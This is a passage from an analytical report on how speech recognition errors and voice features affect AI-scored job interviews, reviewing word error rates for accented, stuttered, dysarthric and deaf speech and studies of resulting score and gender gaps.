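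The 15% figure also does not reflect how much the loss would vary from person to person. One participant who stuttered paused for a total of 77 seconds. At the same rate of deduction, that person would lose more than two standard deviations and have less than a one in 200 chance of passing. Others who stuttered paused less than the average fluent reader and would lose nothing. These pause times come from reading aloud, so the figures for interview answers could be quite different.

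### From detecting a trait to using it

An interview model may not use a trait even if software can detect it in a voice. For example, Whisper's encoder contains information about accent, but a scoring model that receives only Whisper's transcript has no direct access to that information. A model that receives the audio might still give accent little or no weight. Lin and colleagues cite a large evaluation of software that recognises emotion from speech, in which bias in the embeddings did not always match gaps in performance between groups. Researchers have to examine an interview model's scores to establish that it uses a trait.

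Booth and colleagues compared scores in their mock interviews by gender, but not by disability or origin. They left gender out of the model's inputs but kept features that often reveal it, such as pitch and shimmer. Human raters scored women 0.11 standard deviations higher than men on hireability, and the model widened the gap to 0.37. Choosing the top tenth by the raters' scores selected 10% of both women and men, while using the model's scores selected 11% of women and 8% of men. The gap may have widened partly because the model's scores had a narrower range, which makes any difference larger when measured in standard deviations. The model also used words and facial movements, so the voice features may not have caused the wider gap.

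## How accurately does speech recognition transcribe accented, stuttered and deaf speech?

The best speech recognition systems now get about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud and 5% to 12% wrong when they speak spontaneously, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). In 2005, leading systems got 20% to 30% wrong. Interview answers are mostly spontaneous, so 5% to 12% is the better baseline for an applicant with typical speech. Error rates are higher for many people with regional or foreign accents, and much higher for people who stutter severely and for many deaf people. But few tests cover these groups on the newest systems, and companies have updated several of the systems since researchers tested them.

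### Regional and ethnic dialects

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on nearly 20 hours of conversational speech from interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The study matched clips by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and it was highest for Black men, at 41%. All five systems made more errors on Black speakers' words. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers.

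The gap seems to come from pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. The systems' vocabularies covered 98% to 99% of the words that both groups used, and the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Error rates also rose with the number of dialect features in a person's speech. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few features of African American English, the median error rate was 20%, close to the rates for white speakers at two sites in California (15% and 18%). The median was 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, where Black speakers used the most features. Only 13 speakers came from Rochester and 21 from Princeville, so these rates may not be typical of either place.

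In *Uneven success*, Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022) tested Microsoft's system on conversational speech and also found more phonetic errors for nonwhite speakers. Pronunciations that vary between social groups accounted for 20% of the errors, a substantial share for a short list of dialect features, though most errors had other causes.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, including Wassink, 2025) later compared four commercial systems. It used recordings of 16 native English speakers from Washington State, four from each of four groups, including the Yakama, a Native American people. Each speaker read single words in the sentence "write ___ today". The table gives the word error rates.

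| System | African American | White | ChicanX (Mexican American) | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The choice of system mattered at least as much as the speaker's group. Amazon's system made fewer errors for its worst-served group than any of the other three systems made for white speakers. With four people in a group, one speaker who is hard to transcribe can shift the average a lot. In an interview, the rest of the sentence would often rule out typical errors such as "cot" for "caught" and "pin" for "pen". Scott and colleagues ran the systems in 2022, although the paper came out in 2025.

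Recordings from everyday settings can produce far worse results. *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested Amazon's software and OpenAI's Whisper on conversations between patients and nurses in home care. Amazon's general-purpose system averaged a 59% WER and Whisper 84%, and both did better for white patients than for Black patients. An applicant who records answers at home probably has less background noise and nobody talking over them, so error rates in interviews are likely lower. The results still suggest that vendors should test their systems on recordings from real applicants' devices and homes.

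### Second-language accents

Hirevue has published word error rates (WERs) by accent for Rev.ai, which transcribes its AI-scored interviews. Before adopting Rev.ai, the company compared it with other services, including Amazon's. The first three rows below come from the section on outside suppliers in Hirevue's 2022 explainability statement, and the last comes from its 2025 statement.

| Speakers | Rev.ai | Other services |
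|---|---|---|
| Average for English in the United States | Below 10% | 15–25% |
| People from Canada | 12% | 17% |
| People from China | 22% | 45% |
| White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants | 7–10% | 15–30% |

The average word error rate (WER) can therefore be below 10% even when the rate for applicants from China is more than twice as high. At 150 words a minute, an answer of average length has about 260 words, which means 26 errors at a WER of 10% and 58 at 22%.

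Hirevue attributes the differences between countries to accent, but the Canadian figure suggests other causes may contribute. Many Canadians sound much like Americans, yet their rate was above the US average. Recording quality or a small sample could explain this. The statement doesn't give the number of speakers.

The 2025 statement repeats the average but leaves out the figures by country. It gives error rates by race and ethnicity instead, and these look better partly because they combine recent immigrants with the many Asian and Hispanic applicants in the United States who grew up speaking English. The average for either group can therefore be low even if recent immigrants have a high error rate.

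In 2021, Zuloaga wrote that Rev.ai had given "highly accurate results" for non-native speakers with various accents. A later summary of Hirevue's AI products claims "near-human accuracy on a variety of accents and dialects". The company estimates that human transcribers get 5% to 10% of words wrong, which is lower than the published error rates of 12% to 22%.

Those rates are also old, since Hirevue had switched to Rev.ai by September 2021. Rev.ai has probably improved for many accents since then, but it is unclear by how much. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) offers some outside support for the average. It compared Rev.ai, Whisper and IBM's software on recordings from PennSound, a poetry archive. Whisper's WER was 9.5% in the main trial, and the three systems were close enough that users would notice little difference. Rev.ai tended to do slightly better on the harder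 recordings. So the large lead over rivals that Hirevue reported may have shrunk, at least for this kind of audio.

These figures don't cover AI Interviewer or recorded interviews that Hirevue transcribes with Google but does not score. Lin and colleagues also cite 2025 research from outside the company, on automatically scored interviews, in which commercial speech recognition transcribed second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers.

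### Stuttering

Speech recognition makes more errors when a stutter is more severe. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić cite 2023 research in which the word error rate reached 49% for people with severe stuttering. The figure does not represent all applicants who stutter.

It is also not obvious what counts as a correct transcript of stuttered speech. Suppose an applicant says, "I l- l- led a team of of nine people", and one program writes "I led a team of nine people" while another writes "I let let led a team of of nine people". A researcher can compare these transcripts with the sentence the applicant intended, which has seven words, or with a verbatim record, which has ten if each fragment counts as a word.

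| Transcript | WER against the intended sentence | WER against the verbatim record |
|---|---|---|
| "I led a team of nine people" | 0% | 30% |
| "I let let led a team of of nine people" | 43% | 20% |

The two methods rank the programs in opposite orders. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) reviewed recent papers from the main speech conferences and found only one that used both methods. Most of the others implicitly scored transcripts against the intended sentence. According to the paper, this can make a system look accurate when it has deleted the stutter. A speech therapist who needs a record of the stutter would want the verbatim version. For an interview, the intended sentence is the better standard, since the employer wants to know about the team of nine people.

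Test recordings can also be easier to transcribe than real interviews. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) used recordings of 48 English speakers from FluencyBank, a collection of stuttered speech. Of the 245 recordings, it excluded 128 conversations between children and adults that contained short or fragmented utterances. Excluding children makes sense for research on hiring, but adults who stutter also produce fragments. The paper tested Whisper-base and two other open models, chosen partly for efficiency, so its results may not apply to the larger systems that vendors buy.

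In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field and surveyed 70 people, including adults who stutter and speech-language pathologists. They write that current speech recognition is widely recognised to fall short in practice for stuttered speech, and they found that research priorities often differ from what these people need. Hirevue does not publish a word error rate for applicants who stutter, but it acknowledged in an old help page that a speech impediment can make transcription less accurate.

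### Dysarthria and cognitive impairment

A single average is even less informative for dysarthria, because the condition ranges from slightly slurred speech to speech that close relatives find hard to follow. *Automated Assessment of Word- and Sentence-Level Speech Intelligibility* notes that accuracy varies between studies and attributes this to differences among speakers and the small amount of disordered speech in training data. According to *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), accuracy depends on how intelligible the person is, how much of their speech the developer has for training, and how the developer adapts the system.

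For people with severe dysarthria, a system trained on the speaker's own voice and limited to a few words can outperform a general one. An interview platform usually has no earlier recordings of the applicant to train on and must recognize whatever words the applicant uses.

*Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* describes software adapted to one patient with severe dysarthria and aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The software correctly identified 73% of 936 recordings of 13 target words. Twelve rehabilitation professionals, who heard a small set of recordings, averaged 57%, with individual scores from 38.5% to 73%. We can't draw conclusions about interviews from one patient and 13 words, but the result suggests that software can sometimes recognize speech that people find hard to understand, and that a human reviewer won't always do better.

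*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) also lists Parkinson's disease and Down syndrome among the conditions that reduce accuracy. It cites a comparison of groups of older adults, based on reading and spontaneous speech, in which WERs ranged from 15% to 34% for people without cognitive impairment and from 23% to 34% for people with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia. Both ranges reached 34%, but only the first group had WERs below 23%.

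The same paper cites a finding that models that detect dementia worked better on transcripts containing ASR errors than on perfect transcripts. The errors evidently carried information about the speaker's condition, so a transcript with errors could be a proxy for disability even though it contains no sound.

### Deaf speech

The widest gap between group averages in these studies is for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. In *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial products: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Chirp and OpenAI's Whisper. They used 850 recordings of 24 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and nine people with normal hearing, from a speech laboratory at the University of Memphis. The average word error rate (WER) across the four systems was 52.6% for the deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers and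 5.0% for those with normal hearing.

Deaf speakers differed enormously from one another.

| Deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers | Average WER |
|---|---|
| High intelligibility | 9.5% |
| Medium intelligibility | 46.6% |
| Low intelligibility | 85.9% |
| Lost hearing after learning to speak | 37.1% |
| Lost hearing before learning to speak | 80.5% |
| Communicate mainly by speech | 19.7% |
| Use both speech and sign language | 51.5% |
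| Communicate mainly in sign language | 70.2% |

The 24 people were divided into three levels of intelligibility, with an average of eight per level, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The ordering is more believable because the trend is the same for all three ways of dividing the speakers.

The American Civil Liberties Union relies on Zhao and colleagues' study in a complaint against Hirevue and Intuit, which makes tax software. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* says that speech recognition gets every other word wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. That matches the study's mean, but the error rate for an individual could be near 10% or above 80%. Zhao and colleagues didn't test Rev.ai, though it's plausible that Rev.ai has similar trouble with deaf speech, since the four large systems they tested did. For race, the complaint cites Koenecke and colleagues and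 Wassink and colleagues, who didn't test Rev.ai either.

The complaint also describes speech recognition errors on the job. D.K., the deaf employee on whose behalf the ACLU filed it, spoke to customers by phone, and Intuit used software to check how closely D.K. followed a script. According to the complaint, the software failed to recognise some of D.K.'s words and reported departures from the script that had not happened, but customers gave positive ratings. If this account is right, the software recognised D.K.'s speech less well than customers did, so its errors were a poor measure of whether D.K. could do the job.

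*Towards more robust speech interactions for deaf and hard of hearing users* (2018) notes that some deaf people are also hard for human listeners to understand. An employer could therefore argue that a high WER reflects speech that colleagues would also find difficult. Zhao and colleagues' figures partly support this, because error rates rose as intelligibility fell. But a WER measures how one program handled a voice, while colleagues become familiar with a person's speech and can ask them to repeat something.

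It isn't clear how much better newer systems would do. In a small trial reported in *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025), one deaf man read a ten-minute news passage aloud, and Whisper got 53% of the words wrong before the researchers adapted it to his voice. This matches the earlier average almost exactly, but it comes from a single speaker and Whisper's "base" version, one of the smallest. A longer paper on the same system, also called *EvolveCaptions* (2025), notes that Whisper's good results on standard benchmarks don't consistently extend to atypical speech. General progress in ASR is therefore weak evidence of progress for deaf speakers, and the 52.6% figure is equally weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

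### Extra words, missing words and invented text

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) picks the most probable sequence of words based on the sounds in a recording and which words tend to follow one another. This works well when the sounds are close to those in the training data. When they aren't, the software may transcribe an unusually pronounced word as a common word the speaker never said.

Speech recognition can transcribe a repeated syllable as an extra word, turning "l- l- led" into "let let led". These insertions can push the word error rate (WER) above 100%, because the formula divides the number of errors by the number of words the person spoke. A single insertion may not matter to a reader who can see what the applicant meant, but it may change the output of a program that counts words or converts them into numbers.

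A stuttering block can cause an error before transcription begins. Software in a live interview often treats a long enough silence as the end of the applicant's turn. Lin and colleagues explain that these rules are based on pause lengths that don't hold for everyone. If an applicant blocks before the last word of "I led a team of nine", the program may cut in before they can say it. The software could transcribe everything it received correctly, so a WER calculated on the captured audio wouldn't count the missing word. One-way interviews usually carry less of this risk if the applicant decides when to stop recording, though a time limit can still cut off a slow speaker.

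Software also leaves out words when it misses quiet speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested recent dictation systems, all of which got only 0.8% to 2.5% of words wrong in normal speech. But when people whispered, four of the systems, including Zoom's, left out 26% to 32% of the words. The others left out few, apart from some versions of the Whisper model that the researchers set up themselves. The vocal folds don't vibrate in a whisper, as they do in the quiet speech of someone with Parkinson's, so these percentages may not apply to people with the disease.

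The longer *EvolveCaptions* paper reports that transcripts of deaf speech are missing function words, short grammatical words such as "of" and "not". A missing "of" rarely matters, but dropping "not" from "I did not miss a deadline" reverses the answer.

Whisper can also invent text, which engineers call hallucination. It generates a transcript one piece at a time, much as a chatbot writes a reply, and may continue when there is no speech to transcribe. The PennSound comparison found that it adds words in silent stretches and after the end of a recording. Two runs on the same audio usually produced slightly different transcripts, with different invented text. Long pauses give Whisper more silence in which to add words, so applicants who stutter may be at greater risk.

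Voice activity detection, a common safeguard, removes silence before the audio reaches the recogniser, but it can also remove speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, a version of Whisper with such a filter had a word error rate (WER) of 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispers, where nearly all the errors were missing words. Two other versions of Whisper had WERs of 11.5% and 2.1% on whispers. Knowing which recogniser a vendor uses is therefore not enough to predict its accuracy, because the vendor's settings can matter more.

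### Why an average hides the worst-served speakers

Koenecke and colleagues also counted the clips in which the systems got more than half the words wrong on average. Such clips made up 23% of those from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers, about a 14-fold difference, while average WER was a little under twice as high for Black speakers. The share of these close-to-useless transcripts matters more to an applicant than average WER if a scoring model can tolerate a few errors but not a garbled answer.

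Small groups have little effect on an overall average. If nine applicants in ten have a WER of 8% and the tenth has 22%, the average is 9.4%, which still fits a claim of "below 10%". If 99 applicants in a hundred have a WER of 8% and the other has 80.5%, the rate that Zhao and colleagues found for people deaf since before they learned to speak, the average is 8.7%.

Averaging can reduce their influence further, because researchers often divide total errors by total words, so someone who says less counts for less. At the reading speeds that Yawatkar and colleagues measured, a person who stutters would count for about a fifth less than a person who doesn't in recordings of equal length. If a vendor also excluded recordings that its software couldn't transcribe, the people with the highest error rates would drop out of the average.

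## Do transcription errors change interview scores?

In the most direct test so far, transcription errors had little effect on the gaps between groups' interview scores, even though the software transcribed some groups less accurately than others. The test compared people by second-language status, race and sex, but did not look at people who stutter or are deaf, for whom error rates can be several times higher. A study of tutors found that errors can remove most of a group's lead. Axios warned in *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that recognition errors can lead to biased hiring. The risk is serious for applicants whose transcripts are badly garbled, but the evidence for it is weak when errors are few and scattered.

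### Five transcripts of the same interviews

Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, one with 1,014 people and one with 414. They did this five times, once with human transcribers and four times with automated speech recognition, then trained and tested scoring models on the different transcripts. Because the recordings stayed the same, they could see how much the choice of transcript affected the scores.

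The researchers compared people who spoke English as a second language with people who did not, people of colour (and, separately, Black people) with white people, and men with women. The commercial speech recognition services had significant accuracy gaps in nearly all of these comparisons, though the size of the gaps varied by service. These gaps did not lead to meaningful measurement bias in the interview scores.

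Hickman and colleagues tested for that bias in two ways, both of which compare a model's scores with the observed scores it is meant to reproduce, such as human ratings. The test of differential means checks whether the gap between two groups' averages is different in the model's scores than in the observed scores. The test of differential correlations checks whether the model's scores correlate as strongly with the observed scores in one group as in the other.

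An invented example shows why they needed both. Suppose four applicants from one group receive these scores, and the software reproduces everyone else's scores perfectly.

| Applicant | Observed score | Software that deducts half a point | Software that swaps neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3.5 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
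| Correlation with observed score | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The deduction lowers the group's average but leaves the correlation perfect, so only the test of means would detect it. The test of correlations is needed to detect swaps between neighbours, which make the scores less accurate without changing the average. The swaps still harm applicant D, who now ranks below applicant C.

### Why wrong words can leave a score unchanged

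The effect of an error depends on which words it removes or changes. An applicant for a supervisor's job might give this 14-word answer: "I was the manager of the night shift, and I trained the new nurses."

| Transcript | WER | Evidence of leadership that remains |
|---|---|---|
| "I was manager of night shift, and I trained new nurses" | 21% | All of it |
| "I was the member of the night shift, and I trained the new nurses" | 7% | Training, but not managing |
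| "I was the manager of the night shift" | 43% | Managing, but not training |

The first transcript has three times as many errors as the second, but a scoring model would probably treat it almost the same as the original. The missing instances of "the" wouldn't affect a model that counts meaningful words, and they would only slightly change how a language model such as BERT represents the sentence. In the second transcript, one wrong noun removes the applicant's best evidence. In the third, the software missed half the answer.

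Real transcripts contain both harmless and harmful errors. For an experiment on subtitles, *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (Kadoma, 2026) ran recordings of entrepreneurs' talks through several transcription services. Google Meet, the least accurate, dropped the "a" from "I went into a wealth management role", which doesn't affect the meaning. It also turned "So I left my corporate job" into "So I met my pocket job", which would remove a career change from an interview answer.

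Many errors are harmless. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening* (2026) used three versions of Whisper to transcribe spontaneous speech by older people, with word error rates of 8.6% to 10.1%. Nearly half of the errors were missing words, and Whisper tended to leave out hesitations such as "um", which an employer should have little reason to score.

Length also helps. Five answers of average length contain about 1,300 words, so a few scattered errors make up a small part of what the model receives. If the errors are random, some raise the score and others lower it. Suppose a model's scores correlate with raters' scores at .66, as in Liff and colleagues' study, and transcription errors add random variation equal to 5% of the variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation). The new correlation is

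.66 / √1.05 = .64

A drop of .02 would be too small to detect reliably in a sample of 1,014 people. Even if the added variation were ten times larger, at 50% of the variance, the correlation would still be .54. So a group's scores can be only slightly less accurate even when its transcripts are noticeably worse.

Training can reduce the effect further, because a model trained on ASR transcripts can learn to give less weight to words that the software often gets wrong. Large language models (LLMs) may also repair an error from its context. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (Pulikodan, K and colleagues, 2025) studies how well LLMs correct such errors and proposes a new accuracy measure for software that passes transcripts to an LLM. But an LLM can't recover a fact that is missing from the transcript. It might guess that "pocket job" is wrong,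 but "member of the night shift" contains no sign of an error.

Hickman and colleagues' result is good evidence that transcription errors don't shift whole groups' scores by much, but it can't rule out large losses for the few applicants whose transcripts are unusable. If 2% of second-language speakers each lost a full standard deviation because of bad transcripts, their group's average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations.

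### Tutors whose lead disappeared

Errors had a larger effect in research on software that gives feedback to online mathematics tutors. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, studied a system that transcribes lessons with Whisper and counts "talk moves", ways of speaking that help students learn, such as asking a student to explain their reasoning. The system counted them with a version of RoBERTa, the same language model that Hirevue adapted for its scored interviews.

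The researchers matched 7,292 utterances by 13 Black and 13 white tutors on length, sound quality and the tutors' pronouns and approximate age. Experts had already marked the talk moves using human transcripts. The table gives the share of utterances that contained a talk move.

| Who counted, and from which transcript | Black tutors | White tutors | Black tutors' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, human transcript | 27.1% | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
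| Software, human transcript | 25.5% | 22.2% | 3.3 points |
| Software, Whisper transcript | 20.2% | 19.8% | 0.4 points |

The software preserved most of the Black tutors' lead when it received accurate text, so the loss came from transcription. In these recordings, Whisper's word error rate was 44% for Black tutors and 32% for white tutors. As in Koenecke and colleagues' study, the gap remained when both groups said the same phrases.

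Black tutors' estimated advantage was smaller with Whisper's transcripts than with human ones, but calling it erased, as Ezema and colleagues do, is slightly too strong. After they adjusted for repeated measurements of the same tutors, the odds that an utterance contained a talk move were 1.56 times as high for Black tutors with human transcripts and 1.31 times as high with Whisper's. The second figure is not statistically significant, but it is still above 1. With 26 tutors, the size of the loss is uncertain.

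Several differences could explain why errors mattered here and not in Hickman and colleagues' interviews. Classrooms are noisy, so the error rates were far above those of a typical interview. The software classified one utterance at a time, so it couldn't use the rest of an answer to make up for a lost word. A missing word can easily cause the software to miss a talk move but will seldom cause it to detect one that isn't there, so the errors mostly lowered the count. The counts did fall for both groups, and fell further for the group with more errors.

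An interview system that gives credit for each piece of evidence could behave similarly. If the employer's criteria include managing people, a transcription error that changes "manager" to "member" can only reduce the applicant's credit. Errors have more chance to cancel out when a model weighs the general wording of a long answer.

The tutoring software was trained on human transcripts but used with Whisper's, and this mismatch may have widened the accuracy gap between Black and white tutors. When Ezema and colleagues trained it on both kinds of transcript, the gap narrowed, but by less than half. Adapting Whisper to the tutors' speech worked better. After training on roughly equal numbers of utterances from Black and white tutors, Whisper's WER fell from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors. The software then recognised Black tutors' talk moves more accurately,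 though some bias remained.

### Scores for stuttered and deaf speech

Hickman and colleagues did not compare applicants by disability, so their result may not extend to people who stutter. *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025) tested Whisper on podcasts with people who stutter and found that repeated sounds, as in "m-m-manager", led it to invent text more than 20% of the time. Unlike a dropped "the", invented text can add claims that the applicant never made. It may also occur mostly in the answers of the people who stutter most, so it would not average out across a group.

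For some deaf applicants, the transcript may contain too little to score. Averaging could not recover the content of an answer transcribed at the 80.5% word error rate that Zhao and colleagues found for people who were deaf before they learned to speak.

The closest test of disabled speakers' scores comes from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. *Use of Automated Scoring in Spoken Language Assessments for Test Takers* (Loukina and Buzick, 2017) examined how SpeechRater, software that scores spoken answers, scored six answers per person from two groups. One group had documented speech or hearing impairments and received accommodations. The other group's answers had been referred to a scoring leader by human raters who heard signs of a speech impairment.

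SpeechRater tended to give both groups higher scores than human raters did. The WER was also higher for these groups in a smaller subsample, so Loukina and Buzick suggest that transcription errors contributed to the disagreement. The software may have replaced unclear words with common, correct ones, which made the speaker's English look better than it sounded. Or the raters may have marked people down for their impairments. The study was small and exploratory, and an English exam rewards different things from a job interview. But the study gives a reason not to assume that transcription errors always lower a disabled person's score.

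The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), an American nonprofit, asked disabled participants to complete several hiring assessments, including an AI-scored video interview, and then interviewed them about the experience. These accounts can reveal barriers that a score comparison would miss, such as instructions a blind applicant can't read, but they can't show whether the scores were accurate. To test accuracy for stuttered or deaf speech, researchers would need to repeat Hickman and colleagues' design with applicants who stutter or are deaf, and report individual losses as well as averages.

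### Interviews that the software sets aside

Hirevue leaves answers with too little content to human reviewers, which can prevent some bad scores. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls this "thresholding" and reports that it affected about 5% of all videos. In the case ORCAA examined, the employer invited the highest-ranked applicants to an in-person interview, rejected the lowest-ranked and sent only those in between to a human reviewer.

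The software set aside more interviews with minority applicants for human review, largely because of the short answers that Kahn described. Hirevue checked that its training data contained enough of these answers and then began scoring them automatically, which closed the gap. But the change may not have helped these applicants, whose nearly empty answers now got an automated score instead of a human review.

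Hirevue had not finished its work on accents. It had compared native and non-native English speakers, but ORCAA does not give the result. Hirevue had not yet looked at regional accents, and it was still working with a transcription vendor to learn how accents might affect scores. ORCAA describes the planned work on disability and national origin as "more exploratory", because employers often don't collect data on them. Hirevue's check for proxies didn't cover them either, since it tested each variable for correlation only with race, gender and age.

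ORCAA accepted Hirevue's word on which fixes were complete. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) reports that several publications accused the company of mischaracterising the audit, and Hirevue replied that it had made the full report public. ORCAA's report is useful for its 5% figure and its list of open questions, but it contains no test of whether transcription errors changed anyone's score. Hirevue's chief executive told Kahn that about 20% of its customers used automated scoring at the time and that the others had people review the videos.

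Thresholding also depends on recognising a bad transcript. A nearly empty transcript is easy to detect, but one full of plausible wrong words has enough content to pass. An applicant could therefore receive a score when the software substitutes or invents words, while an applicant whose speech it can't transcribe at all would get a human review.

### When people read the transcript

Human reviewers may not notice the errors either. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) found that many of the wrong words in ASR transcripts sounded like the right ones and made sense in context. Even the most accurate transcript had two incorrect place names. If a transcript gives the wrong city or firm for an applicant's past job, a recruiter who doesn't listen to the recording has no reason to doubt it.

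Transcription errors can also affect a reviewer who hears the speaker. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 American crowdworkers one-minute clips of talks by South Asian men. Each participant saw one clip with accurate subtitles and one with errors. The researchers used AI to give the same speaker either an American or an Indian accent, so appearance could not explain the results. Participants rated both the speaker and the talk lower when the subtitles contained errors.

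The penalty did not differ detectably between the two accents. But someone whose accent causes more transcription errors would be penalized more often, even if reviewers treated all accents alike. The faulty subtitles had an average word error rate of about 32%, so the effect of a typical interview transcript may be much smaller. Employers could reduce the risk by having reviewers watch the recording without the transcript.

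### Culture and wording

Applicants from different countries can also score differently because of how they phrase their answers. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) collected recorded interviews from 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. They transcribed the answers with Whisper, replaced names and places with placeholders, and asked two LLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, to rate each transcript as a recruiter would.

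Both models scored the Indian transcripts lower than the UK ones on hireability, overall impression and storytelling, and GPT-4o also scored them lower on self-promotion. Median ratings ranged from 2 to 2.75 out of 5 for the Indian group and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK group. After Rao and colleagues adjusted for features such as sentence length, vocabulary and hedging words, the UK group still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling.

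Names did not seem to affect the models' scores. In a separate experiment, the researchers added names suggesting different genders, regions or castes to 50 of the Indian transcripts and found no robust effect on GPT-4o's scores. The original gap appeared in transcripts without names, so an employer could not remove it by hiding applicants' identities.

It's much less clear that bias explains the gap. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 from one university, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe. The comparison also lacks human ratings of the same answers, so it can't separate unfair scoring from a real difference in the answers. Hickman and colleagues could separate them because they had observed scores for everyone.

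Whisper's errors may have contributed too. Rao and colleagues checked 30% of the transcripts by hand and found that most errors involved names, which the placeholders removed. Whisper's punctuation could have a less obvious effect, because it partly determines how long the "sentences" in a transcript are. If Whisper punctuates Indian English differently, an LLM could judge an answer to be rambling because of the transcription.

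Transcription errors can also affect feedback. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) tested LLMs on scoring Whisper transcripts of interviews, identifying errors and suggesting improvements. An LLM that receives only the text can't distinguish the applicant's mistakes from the transcription software's, so it might advise someone to work on their grammar because Whisper dropped their articles.

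## What happens when a model scores the sound itself?

When researchers added measurements of voice and video to a model that scored applicants' words, its agreement with human raters barely improved. Speech language models, which take the recording as input, sometimes change a hiring decision when only the voice changes. Experiments have not yet shown which accents put applicants at a disadvantage in those decisions, and the main experiments did not include people who stutter or are deaf.

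### Words, voice and video compared

For *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2021), Booth, Hickman and colleagues collected mock interviews for a team leader job from 733 people, mostly university students. At least three trained raters judged how hireable each person was. The researchers selected 262 men and 262 women with almost equal average ratings, so that any gender gap in the results would come mainly from the models. They trained one model on about 5,650 features of the words, one on 125 features of the voice, one on 250 features of the face and body, and one on all three sets combined.

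| Inputs | Agreement with raters | Success at telling women from men | Agreement for women minus agreement for men | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | .45 | 73% | .04 | .87 |
| Voice | .35 | 99% | .07 | .87 |
| Video | .16 | 79% | .15 | .52 |
| All three | .46 | 98% | .09 | .76 |

Agreement is the correlation between the model's and the raters' rankings of applicants. The second column shows how often a model trained on the same features to detect gender would pick out the woman from a random pair of one woman and one man. The selection ratio is the lower of the two genders' selection rates divided by the higher, assuming an employer takes the top 10% of applicants.

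Scores based on voice alone agreed fairly well with the raters, but adding voice and video to the words raised agreement by only .01, so most of the information in the voice must have overlapped with the words. The combined model was also less fair than the words-only model, because its agreement with the raters differed more between women and men and its selection ratio was lower.

US regulators often treat a selection ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule selects a protected group at a substantially lower rate. But the ratio always divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so chance alone pulls it below 1. If an employer picked 52 of these 524 people at random, the ratio would average about 0.82. The 0.87 for words and for voice is therefore no evidence of a gap, and the 0.76 for the combined model is weak evidence. The 0.52 for video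 is much harder to attribute to chance, so video probably did more than voice to make selection uneven.

The study had no model that combined words and voice without video, but it came close when the researchers tried to remove gender from the inputs. They repeatedly deleted the ten features that best predicted gender, until a model could no longer distinguish women from men. This left the combined model with about 3,760 word features, eight voice features and no video features. Its agreement with the raters was .38, compared with .36 for words alone after the same treatment, so the eight voice features added little. The voice-only model's agreement fell much further, from .35 to .11. Losing most of its features would weaken any model, but the size of the drop suggests that the voice features that predicted the raters' judgements were largely the same ones that revealed gender.

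These results may understate the risk for other groups. Women and men had equal average ratings, so favouring either would have done little to help a model predict the ratings. If raters marked down people who stutter, a model could predict their ratings better by scoring them lower too.

In their other 2021 paper, on 511 students who answered the same questions, Booth and colleagues did not match the groups. Their model widened the raters' gender gap for hireability and most personality traits, whichever gender the raters had scored higher. Raters scored women 0.34 standard deviations higher than men on conscientiousness, and the model scored them 0.61 higher. On emotional stability, raters scored men 0.36 higher than women, and the model scored them 0.66 higher. The selection ratio for conscientiousness was already low at .36 with the raters' scores, and it fell to .14 with the model's.

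Yet the model's hireability scores agreed with the raters' almost equally well for women (.43) and men (.44). A vendor that compared only its software's accuracy for the two groups would have missed the wider gap.

### Hiring decisions by speech language models

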